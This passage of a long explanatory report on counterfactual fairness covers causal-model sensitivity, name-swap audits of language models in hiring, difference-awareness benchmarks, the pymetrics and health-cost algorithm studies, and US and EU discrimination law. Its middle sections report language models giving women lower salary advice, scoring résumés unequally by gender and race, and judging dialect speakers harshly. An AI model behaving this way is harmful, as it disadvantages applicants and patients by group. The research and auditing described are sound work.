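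How much protection this offers depends on the settings. At the loosest setting, δ = 0.5, a person's prediction may change by more than ε with a probability of one half. The condition also has to hold for only 95% of people, so 50 in every 1,000 may have no guarantee. Requiring the exact standard instead can rule out every predictor except a constant one, even with only two causal models, as in the coin example.

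A developer could instead give each model a probability and average over them. Russell and colleagues reject this because a person's averaged prediction might be seriously unfair in one of the models, or even in all of them. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) proposes a stricter way to combine the views of several experts. In one version, the developer removes every variable that any expert considers a descendant of the protected attribute, then merges what remains of the experts' graphs. A single expert can therefore exclude a variable, and there may be nothing left to merge.

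All these methods protect people only against errors in assumptions on which the listed models differ. Both law-school models assume that no hidden factor is correlated with race. If that is false, a predictor can be counterfactually fair under both models and still be unfair.

### Sensitivity to hidden correlations

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, asked how unfair a predictor becomes if its model omits a hidden common cause. They built a fair predictor for the law-school data from a model in which race affects college grades and test scores, grades also affect test scores, and the two error terms are independent. They then supposed that the error terms actually had a correlation p, as they might if motivation raised both grades and test scores. For each value of p, they refitted the model, used it to compute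 everyone's counterfactual records, and gave those records to the original predictor. They measured unfairness as the average squared change in the predictions.

Unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, stayed nearly flat between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small misfit in the model caused the early jump and that numerical problems caused the late rise. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with job, manager and organisation, with race as the protected attribute. In both datasets, the fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than ordinary predictors at every level of correlation, whether or not those used race.

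That comparison does not measure all the predictors in the same way. Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far the ordinary predictors' predictions were from the fair predictor's, rather than how much those predictions change with race. By this measure, a predictor that gives everyone the same number would count as unfair, even though race could never change its output.

The fair predictor's low scores may also be due more to the kind of hidden cause than to the predictor. Suppose one group averages 1 point lower on grades and 3 points lower on the test, and all the equations are linear with no interactions. A correlation between the error terms changes how the model divides the 3-point gap between the effect of grades and the direct effect of race. But the total is still 3 points, so a predictor that removes the whole gap is still fair. In this experiment, unfairness could arise only because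 the equations were more complicated than that or the fitting was imperfect.

The experiments did not include a factor correlated with race itself, which is more dangerous, as in the earlier example where region accounted for 4 points of a 10-point gap. They also all assumed additive errors, so they did not vary the correlation between the scores a person would have in the two groups.

Sensitivity analysis is still a useful way to report a result. An auditor can decide how much unfairness would be unacceptable, calculate how strong a hidden correlation would have to be to produce it, and ask experts whether a correlation that strong is plausible. Kilbertus and colleagues take this approach from medical statistics, where researchers used it to ask whether a hidden cause could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

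### When the graph itself is uncertain

The studies so far used causal graphs that researchers drew by hand. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, published in January 2026, describes a method that learns many graphs from the data. The method repeatedly resamples the records, runs a graph-learning algorithm on each sample, and lists every graph that fits. It then computes counterfactuals from each graph and counts how many of a classifier's decisions would change.

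The researchers tested this on 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute A and two other features, X₁ and X₂. A was set by a coin flip, so nothing else in the simulation caused it. The classifier used only X₁ and X₂. The table shows the share of rejected people who would have been accepted if A had been 1 instead of 0, with the range that covers 95% of the graphs. These figures are for a gradient-boosted classifier, and two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

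| Constraint on the graphs | Decisions that change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 0% to 67.8% |
| X₁ and X₂ cannot cause A | 59.5% | 50.3% to 71.2% |
| A cannot directly cause X₁ | 0.3% | 0% to 4.8% |
| A cannot directly cause X₂ | 18.7% | 0% to 64.4% |

All rows used the same records and classifier. Under the correct constraint that nothing causes A, most of the rejected people would have been accepted had they belonged to the other group, but under the constraint that A cannot directly cause X₁, almost none would have been. The second constraint lets the algorithm account for the correlation between A and X₁ with an arrow from X₁ to A, and in such a graph changing A does not change X₁.

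*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* presents the width of the range as a guide to how reliable an audit is, but the narrowest range in the table, from 0% to 4.8%, is wrong. The width does not show whether the chosen constraints are true, because it only measures how much the results vary between graphs that satisfy them.

The researchers also examined classifiers that predict reoffending from the COMPAS data without using race. They required race, age and sex to come before all other variables in the causal graph. Of the Black defendants predicted to reoffend, 28%, 37% or 39%, depending on the type of classifier, would have been predicted not to reoffend had they been white. For the gradient-boosted classifier, the share rounded to 28.2% under each of 352 graphs.

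This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the graphs agree partly through shared assumptions. The method assumes linear equations and no hidden variables. If race also comes first, the graphs that fit the data well will tend to give nearly the same total effect of race on each record, however they arrange the arrows in between. The 3-point gap in the previous example stayed at 3 points for the same reason. A hidden factor correlated with race could make all the graphs wrong.

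In the Adult census data, the conclusion depended on the constraints. Without any, the audit found no clear discrimination by sex, with wide uncertainty for one type of change. When the researchers required sex, race, age and native country to come first in the causal order, the audit found discrimination against women with high confidence. But Fawkes and colleagues showed that no standard causal model can give the right counterfactuals for sex in this dataset, because of how people were selected into it. Classifiers may well treat women unfairly in these data, but confidence across many such causal models is not evidence that any of them is right.

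### Edited photographs as counterfactuals

With images, researchers can make a counterfactual and look at it. Jung and colleagues used an editing program that follows text instructions to change the apparent sex of people in two collections of photographs, one of celebrities and one called LFW. They began with 720 edited pairs from the celebrity collection and 632 from LFW. Five annotators judged whether each edit was correct, and Jung and colleagues kept only the pairs that at least three approved, which left 230 celebrity pairs and 144 LFW pairs. Five other annotators then checked those pairs and found that the edit had changed the person's apparent sex in over 96% of them.

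As described earlier, training on edited pairs made a hair-color classifier more consistent but increased its violation of equalized odds. The consistency result rests on these 230 celebrity pairs. After the training, the classifier gave different answers for about 6 of them, down from about 24. The group gap comes from the full test set, so it does not depend on the small number of edited photographs. In LFW, where the classifier detected smiles, the same training cut inconsistent answers from 18.06% to 9.20%, while the group gap grew slightly, from 7.66 to 8.74 percentage points.

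Jung and colleagues also tested methods designed to treat groups equally. One of them reduced the group gap in LFW from 7.66 to 2.15 points but only reduced inconsistent answers from 18.06% to 16.07%. In the celebrity photographs, the same method more than halved both measures. Improving one kind of fairness can therefore improve the other, but it does not do so reliably.

One classifier did well on both measures in the celebrity photographs. Jung and colleagues trained it to reproduce the average of an ordinary classifier's responses to the original and edited versions of each photograph. The ordinary classifier relied less on hair length than the one trained only for consistency, so the new classifier, which learned from it, also relied less on hair length. The new classifier's accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 95.5% for the ordinary classifier.

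An edited photograph still reflects somebody's judgment about what would change if the person were of a different sex. The annotators' guidelines listed nine bodily features and one that is not bodily, makeup. Jung and colleagues included makeup because the editing program tended to remove it when making women look like men, and rejecting those pairs would have meant discarding too many photographs.

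They avoided this problem in another experiment by inventing the protected attribute. They sorted small photographs of ten kinds of object into two classes, then added grainy noise to some and changed the contrast of others. Noise stood in for sex and contrast for hair length. The researchers could produce the true counterfactual because they could make the same photograph with or without the noise. When noise and contrast were strongly correlated, training for consistency cut changed answers from 17.90% to 2.05% but increased the group gap from 27.46 to 33.23 points. The imitation method reduced both, to 2.85% and 7.30 points.

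This is the clearest evidence in the study that a classifier can be consistent for each individual and still treat groups unequally, because the counterfactual is known. It shows that this can happen when a feature is correlated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. Experiments with noise and contrast cannot settle whether hair length is such a feature.

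## Paired-input tests of language models

Paired-input tests of language models swap a name, a pronoun or a stated group in a prompt. Text is simpler to edit than a photograph, so researchers can easily run many of these tests. Much of this research concerns hiring and follows the method of audit studies that sent employers matched résumés. *JobFair* (2024), for example, asks models to score a male, a female and a neutral version of each résumé, and cites Kusner and colleagues as an inspiration.

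The swap leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged, including anything the applicant's group may have affected. Suppose a model marks applicants down for a career break spent looking after children. Both versions of the résumé contain the break and lose the same number of points, so the model passes the test. It could still fail counterfactual fairness, because many women with such a break would not have taken one if they had been men.

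### A name-swap audit of fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for 6,006 real job postings in the United States. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model received one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

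GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, returned a yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. That gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points a 2022 field experiment found among large US employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

An earlier study, described in Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, tested three language models across nine occupations and found that white-associated names did better in 85.1% of cases. This figure is how often those names did better, not by how much, so it cannot be compared directly with a gap in percentage points. But the two studies disagree about the direction of the bias, and a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

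### Small gaps and unequal pairs

An average gap near zero does not mean that a model treated each pair alike. Among n pairs, let b be the number in which only the applicant with the white name gets a yes, and c the number in which only the applicant with the Black name does. Then

average gap = (b − c)/n,

share of pairs with different answers = (b + c)/n.

If b and c are both large and nearly equal, the gap disappears but the differences remain. The counts from Gao and colleagues show how far apart the two measures can be:

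| Model | Only the white name gets a yes (b) | Only the Black name gets a yes (c) | Average gap, in points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap, yet it gave different answers within more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did. GPT-oss-120b approved only about 13% of applicants, so more than two in five of those it approved would have been rejected under the other name in their pair. Gemma-4-31B had a significant gap but was the most consistent of the four.

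These figures do not show that race caused each different answer. A model might react to a particular name for reasons unrelated to race, or its answers might vary slightly even when the prompt stays the same. A researcher could check by swapping one white name for another. If that also changed 7% of the answers, the model would be erratic, and there would be no sign that race mattered. Gao and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Google includes one in its course exercise, where two identical applicants from the same group get different predictions. The course seems right to say that this does not violate counterfactual fairness but may point to a wider problem with the model.

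Averages can also hide differences between smaller groups. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarizes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favored women but put Black men at a disadvantage. If Black women gained as much as Black men lost, an audit that compared only Black and white applicants overall would show no gap.

### Models that write résumés and then score them

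*Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026) tests models at two stages of a job application. Six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompt (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026). They then had models score the résumés and suggest salaries.

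Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a Russian news article on the study, that the résumés written for women put more stress on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier on the remaining text, and it identified the assigned gender 81% of the time. An employer who deleted the names would therefore leave a strong proxy for gender in the text.

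In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's. Where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, their scores were higher by about the same amount. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a business-school professor quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another, and wants auditors to check each occupation separately. *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, a study of over 14,000 synthetic Mexican CVs, found a similar bias in traditionally masculine jobs, where a model gave women's CVs higher scores when they carried a man's name and gender.

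Even a 2.7% difference in scores can change who makes a shortlist, because a shortlist has a cutoff. In a simulation of hiring for the occupations with the fewest women, female applicants were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

The study also separated the effect of the gender label from the effect of the wording. Models scored the same document differently when only the stated gender changed, and the wording they had chosen for men and women affected the scores as well. Some invented scores show why this matters for paired-input tests:

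| | Labelled as a man | Labelled as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Text written for a man | 80 | 79 |
| Text written for a woman | 78.5 | 77.5 |

An auditor who swaps the gender label on a finished résumé finds a difference of 1 point. If the gender changes before the first model writes the résumé, the difference is 2.5 points, because the text changes too. Deleting the label before screening would still leave a difference of 1.5 points.

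The 2.5-point comparison is closer to the 2017 definition, since it changes A and then recomputes something that A affects. Researchers can rerun the writing model with a different gender but not an applicant's schooling or career, so even this test captures only part of what counterfactual fairness covers.

The writing stage may matter less when applicants supply the facts. When the prompts included detailed education and experience, the résumés written for men and women became more alike, though the bias in scoring remained. Without such details, a model can invent substantive differences between candidates. Walsh, writing for the University of California, describes an experiment with nearly 40,000 résumés in which ChatGPT assumed that women were younger and less experienced. A screening model that did not use gender would still rate those women lower.

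### Sensitivity to the task, the signal and the instructions

Gao and colleagues found no significant gender gap in the interview decisions of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Llama 3.3 70B slightly favored women. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked these three models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 what salary a job candidate should aim for. All four recommended higher salaries to candidates with men's names and pronouns. The difference ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

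Born and colleagues also had the models rank 25 things that a candidate could negotiate. The models gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to company shares and relocation assistance for men. These differences closely matched how 500 US adults had rated the same items as typical of a caregiver or a breadwinner. If women do on average care more about parental leave, the rankings could be defended as useful personalization, although the prompts included nothing about the candidates' families or preferences. The salary advice is harder to defend this way, because a lower target doesn't help a candidate, whatever her family plans.

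Test results can depend on how the prompt signals group membership. In *Automating inequality?*, when the prompt stated the applicant's gender, models suggested salaries 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When a name conveyed the gender instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 suggested more.

Dialect can also signal race. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English. In hypothetical trials, the models were also more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. The prompts did not mention race, and the same models gave much more favorable answers when asked openly about Black people. The audit by Gao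 and colleagues used names, so its finding that newer models no longer favor white applicants does not show how those models respond to dialect.

In *Automating inequality?*, instructing the models to be gender-neutral made almost no difference, while instructing them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation. Giving a model more information about the applicant may reduce bias, depending on the cause. *JobFair* distinguishes statistical bias, in which a model uses gender to infer missing facts, from taste-based bias, which remains however much information the model has. The scoring bias that persisted after the researchers added details looks more like taste-based bias, although a résumé never contains everything an employer might want to know.

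### When identical answers are wrong

A model can also pass a paired-input test by ignoring a difference that matters. Suppose a clothing store bans staff from wearing anything on their heads. It may refuse to make an exception for a job applicant's baseball cap, but US law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab. A model that gives the same answer about both would pass the test but be wrong about one of them.

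Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that research on language models has neglected such cases. They reviewed 37 existing fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups identically. They wrote eight new benchmarks, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four concern facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. The other four depend on values, such as whether there should be a greater effort to bring Black or white Americans into an occupation. Each question offers two groups and a third option that treats them alike. The third option is correct in half of the questions.

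Let A be the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions where the groups should be treated differently, and W the number of times the model wrongly picks a group in the other 1,000. The two scores are

difference awareness = A/1,000,

contextual awareness = A/(A + W).

A model that always chose the third option would pass every test that swapped the groups, but it would score zero on difference awareness. Random guessing gives one third on both scores.

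GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks, but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Among the ten models Wang and colleagues tested, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts that asked a model to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. With such a prompt, for example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

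One objection is that the questions about values have no neutral answer key. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose the third option every time and score zero on that benchmark, without having overlooked any fact about the groups. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of the values behind the benchmarks, and advise against averaging the eight scores. The factual questions avoid this problem, but a model may get them wrong only because it has not learned the relevant statistics. The benchmarks are also less varied than their size suggests. For example, the 1,000 legal questions that call for different treatment are rephrasings of 66 situations.

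Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, offer a different explanation for the low scores. They suggest that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. To test this, they asked models to decide whether group membership was relevant before answering the question. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on three of the benchmarks about values. The last column is calculated from the overall accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report.

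| Benchmark | Prompt | Correct when groups should be treated differently | Correct when they should be treated alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful stereotypes | Direct question | 17% | 97% |
| | Asked to avoid bias | 1% | 98% |
| | Two steps | 42% | 96% |
| Offensive statements | Direct question | 27% | 92% |
| | Asked to avoid bias | 12% | 95% |
| | Two steps | 44% | 94% |
| Affirmative action | Direct question | 77% | 44% |
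| | Asked to avoid bias | 25% | 91% |
| | Two steps | 90% | 14% |

On the first two benchmarks, the two-step prompt brought a real improvement. On affirmative action, it mostly made the model favor different treatment everywhere, because the model judged group membership relevant in 97% of the questions, although it was relevant in only half. Asking the model to avoid bias made it favor the same treatment instead. Whether that counts as backfiring depends on whether wrongly treating groups the same is worse than wrongly treating them differently. The model was much better at applying the distinction than at making it, since its overall accuracy on affirmative action rose from 52% to 86% when the researchers told it which questions called for different treatment.

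Some results do not fit the explanation that models default to equal treatment. On the stereotype questions, four of the smaller models got none of the equal-treatment cases right when asked directly. The experiments limited each answer to a single token, roughly one short word, and a model allowed to reason before answering might do better.

### What a pass or a failure supports

If swapping names across groups changes more answers than swapping names within a group, the model is reacting to the group signal in that task. This is strong evidence of unequal treatment when the task is deciding whom to interview, but the law may require different answers when the question is about religious headwear. A model can also fail this test and still satisfy the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness, as the insurer's predictor X − A does.

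Passing the test supports a claim about its prompts and others like them. If p is the share of pairs in which the model would give different answers, the chance of seeing no differences in n random pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. An auditor who finds no differences in 300 pairs can therefore be fairly confident that p is below 1%. Among 100,000 applicants, that could still leave almost 1,000 whose result depends on their name. The bound does not carry over from interview decisions to salary advice, or from names to dialect. It also does not cover the rest of the résumé, so a model that ignores every name can still penalize wording that another model chose for women.

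## Observed outcomes of systems in use, and what discrimination law asks

Paired-input tests use invented applicants, while the records of a hiring tool in use show what happened to real ones, though not what would have happened to the same people as members of another group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

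Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Employers made the final decisions, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues assume that recruiters seldom considered applicants without a recommendation.

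### Gaps that pooling hid

The usual US yardstick for adverse impact is the four-fifths rule, which flags a selection procedure if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Bommasani and colleagues also required the difference to be statistically significant. With all positions pooled, the tool passed easily, since the lowest rate, for Black applicants, was 90% of the highest. But the rule is meant for one job at a time, and many individual positions failed it:

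| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Group's applications sent to those positions | Group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.62% | 25.87% | 30.70% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.32% | 14.74% | 18.53% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.80% | 1.56% | 2.03% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1.09% |

If the flagged positions had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most-recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants. In the paper they are shares of applications.)

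Pooling results across jobs can hide a gap when groups apply for different jobs. Suppose a system recommends 50% of 800 white applicants and 30% of 200 Black applicants for an analyst job, and 70% of 200 white applicants and 70% of 800 Black applicants for a warehouse job. The pooled rates are 54% for white applicants and 62% for Black applicants, although the analyst recommendations fail the four-fifths rule. At Berkeley, pooling instead produced a gap that mostly vanished within departments.

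Some flagged positions will be false alarms, because a test of hundreds of positions will find a few large gaps by chance. The figures in the table are corrected for this, and without the correction the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would be 17.6%. Missing data are harder to correct for, and only 40% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, but the rates could be wrong in either direction if the people who answered differed from those who did not. The applicants also came from many countries, with London the most common city, so some gaps between racial groups may partly reflect differences between countries.

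The data don't establish the claim in Stanford HAI's summary that the tools increase racial bias. Nobody recorded whom these employers would have picked without the tools, so we don't know whether the gaps would have been larger or smaller.

### A tool that never receives race

The inputs that Bommasani and colleagues describe are features of how people played the games and do not include race. Applicants reported their race separately, and only where the employer allowed the question. The company tried to remove group differences while building its models, which requires some information about groups, but a finished model scored each applicant on gameplay alone.

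Such a tool always passes a paired-input test on race, because changing an applicant's recorded race from Black to white changes none of the model's inputs. The score stays the same for all 4.2 million applications. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out any of the gaps in the table.

Counterfactual fairness depends on whether the applicant would have played differently as a member of another group. Schooling, experience with computer games or the quality of a person's phone might affect play, and race might affect each of them. Or they might only be correlated with race, as region is in the lending example. The gaps in the table could arise either way.

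The data also cannot show whether race caused any one rejection. Suppose a system recommends 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants for a position. Out of 100 Black applicants, it rejects 58, compared with 40 at the white rate. The gap of 18 is a difference between two rates, not a count of people rejected because of their race. Race may have harmed 30 people and helped 12, or made no difference to anyone.

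The study also found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions got no recommendation, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Someone whom related models reject ten times might have been rejected ten times whatever their race, so these rejections can satisfy counterfactual fairness.

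### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Hiring records rarely show how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Medical records are more informative because hospitals learn how sick people are whether or not an algorithm selects them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues used such records to study an algorithm that picked patients for extra-help programs for people with complex needs. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

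The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both groups, but the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses. Selecting patients by health instead of predicted cost would have raised the Black share of those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

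Several common checks would have missed this. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so it would have passed a paired-input test. It was well calibrated for the outcome it predicted. It would also have passed the four-fifths rule, because Black patients had the higher selection rate. They made up about 12% of the sample and almost 18% of those enrolled. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with a separate measure of need.

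Counterfactual fairness handles cost better. If race affects how much the health system spends on a patient, cost is a descendant of race and so is suspect under the standard. But race may also affect health. Suppose a Black patient has five chronic illnesses and would have had four if she were white. A counterfactually fair score has to be the same in both cases, so it cannot count the fifth illness, which still needs treatment. The basic standard could therefore take help away from people whom discrimination had made sick. A path-specific version could avoid this by letting race influence the score through illness but not through spending.

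The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers to try predicting a combination of health and cost, and Black patients' excess of chronic illnesses over white patients with the same scores fell by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the tool, to either show that the tool did not discriminate or stop using it.

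### Disparate treatment and but-for causation

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact is using a practice that harms one group more than others without adequate justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both in employment.

Disparate treatment is the closer of the two to individual consistency. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion applied the but-for test, in which courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps an otherwise identical woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex is a but-for cause of his dismissal.

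This comparison resembles the paired-input test more than the 2017 definition, because everything except sex stays fixed, so the philosophical objections to changing sex alone apply to it too. Justice Alito raised a version of this problem in dissent. He objected that the comparison changes two things, the employee's sex and his sexual orientation. If orientation stays fixed instead of attraction to men, the comparison is with a lesbian, whom the employer would also have fired. The majority thought that an employer who fires both has discriminated twice. On its reading, Title VII protects individuals, so treating men and women equally badly as groups is no defense.

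A correction that makes a model counterfactually fair may break this rule. Under the insurer's X − A, two drivers with the same red-car score pay different prices if they are of different races. Employers have even less room for such corrections, because Title VII has expressly forbidden them since 1991 to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. Adding 2 points to one group's scores, as in the college example, would be unlawful in hiring even if the employer could prove with a perfect causal model that bias had removed exactly 2 points.

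In constitutional cases, courts also want proof of discrimination in the particular decision. Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom a Georgia court had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for 39 nonracial factors, the study found that people charged with killing a white victim were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as people charged with killing a Black victim. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound but rejected the claim by five votes to four, because McCleskey had not shown that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

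The ruling puts defendants in much the same position as the rejected job applicants. Statistics can show that race probably affected some sentences without showing which ones, and if courts require proof for each sentence, they may uphold them all. But the majority noted that courts accept statistics as proof of intent in some other areas, including employment.

### Disparate impact and indirect discrimination

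Disparate-impact law does not require proof that race caused an individual's rejection. It began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black workers than white workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

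Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case has up to three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact.

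An employer who hired only from region R, where the lender in the earlier example made all its loans, could fail at the second step even though the rule is counterfactually fair. Equal overall selection rates do not protect an employer either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency promoted 22.9% of its Black candidates and 13.5% of its white ones, but its first-stage written test had failed a larger share of Black candidates, a disparity that a pooled audit would also have missed. The Court let those who had failed the test sue.

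The pymetrics study provides evidence mainly on the first step. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine how good the applicants were, whether the games predicted job performance, or whether an equally useful model would have had smaller gaps, so they do not conclude that any employer broke the law.

EU law makes a similar distinction. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, someone is treated less favorably than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a hypothetical comparison. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means to it. Other directives apply the same structure to sex, religion, disability,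 age and sexual orientation.

A 2015 case from Bulgaria shows how far this can depart from individual consistency. An electricity company mounted meters about six meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high to read, and at normal height elsewhere. The shopkeeper who complained was not Roma. Her meter would have been in the same place if her ethnicity had been different, so the company's treatment of her was counterfactually fair with respect to her own ethnicity. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could still bring a claim, because the measure disadvantaged her along with the district's Roma residents.

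### Enforcement in the United States in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). By that autumn the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, was dropping disparate-impact cases, according to Carrier Management (2025). Under the EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), which took effect on June 4, 2026, the agency will not "commence, develop, or continue to pursue litigation" based on disparate impact, and will give priority to intentional discrimination.

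Five days later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published the opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion argues that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they permit liability for unequal effects alone and push employers to make decisions based on race. On its reading, disparate impact is only a tool for detecting practices that are likely to conceal intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and the worker would have to offer an equally effective alternative.

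This is a much weaker doctrine than the one in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that high-school graduation requirements and aptitude tests are job-related, although the Court in *Griggs* struck down a diploma requirement and an intelligence test. The opinion also requires plaintiffs to offer an alternative from the start, whereas under the 1991 steps they need one only if the employer has already justified the practice, as the National Women's Law Center (2026) explains in its reply. A pymetrics client could probably meet the new test by pointing out that the model was trained on data from people who already do the job, and might never have to show that the games predict good work.

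Title VI of the same law covers organizations that receive federal money, and other agencies have removed disparate impact from their rules under it. The Justice Department did so in December 2025. Transportation followed in June 2026 and Labor in July, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). These changes may matter more than the EEOC's, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact rules under Title VI, so nobody else can enforce a rule once an agency drops it.

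Private individuals can still sue under Title VII. An executive order cannot repeal the 1991 statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions do not bind courts. The best-known case about automated hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* cites it as a reminder that courts may judge AI tools by their effects. Derek Mobley sued after employers that used Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2025 a federal court in California conditionally allowed him to represent other applicants aged 40 and over. Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that defends employers, expects that decision to encourage similar suits.

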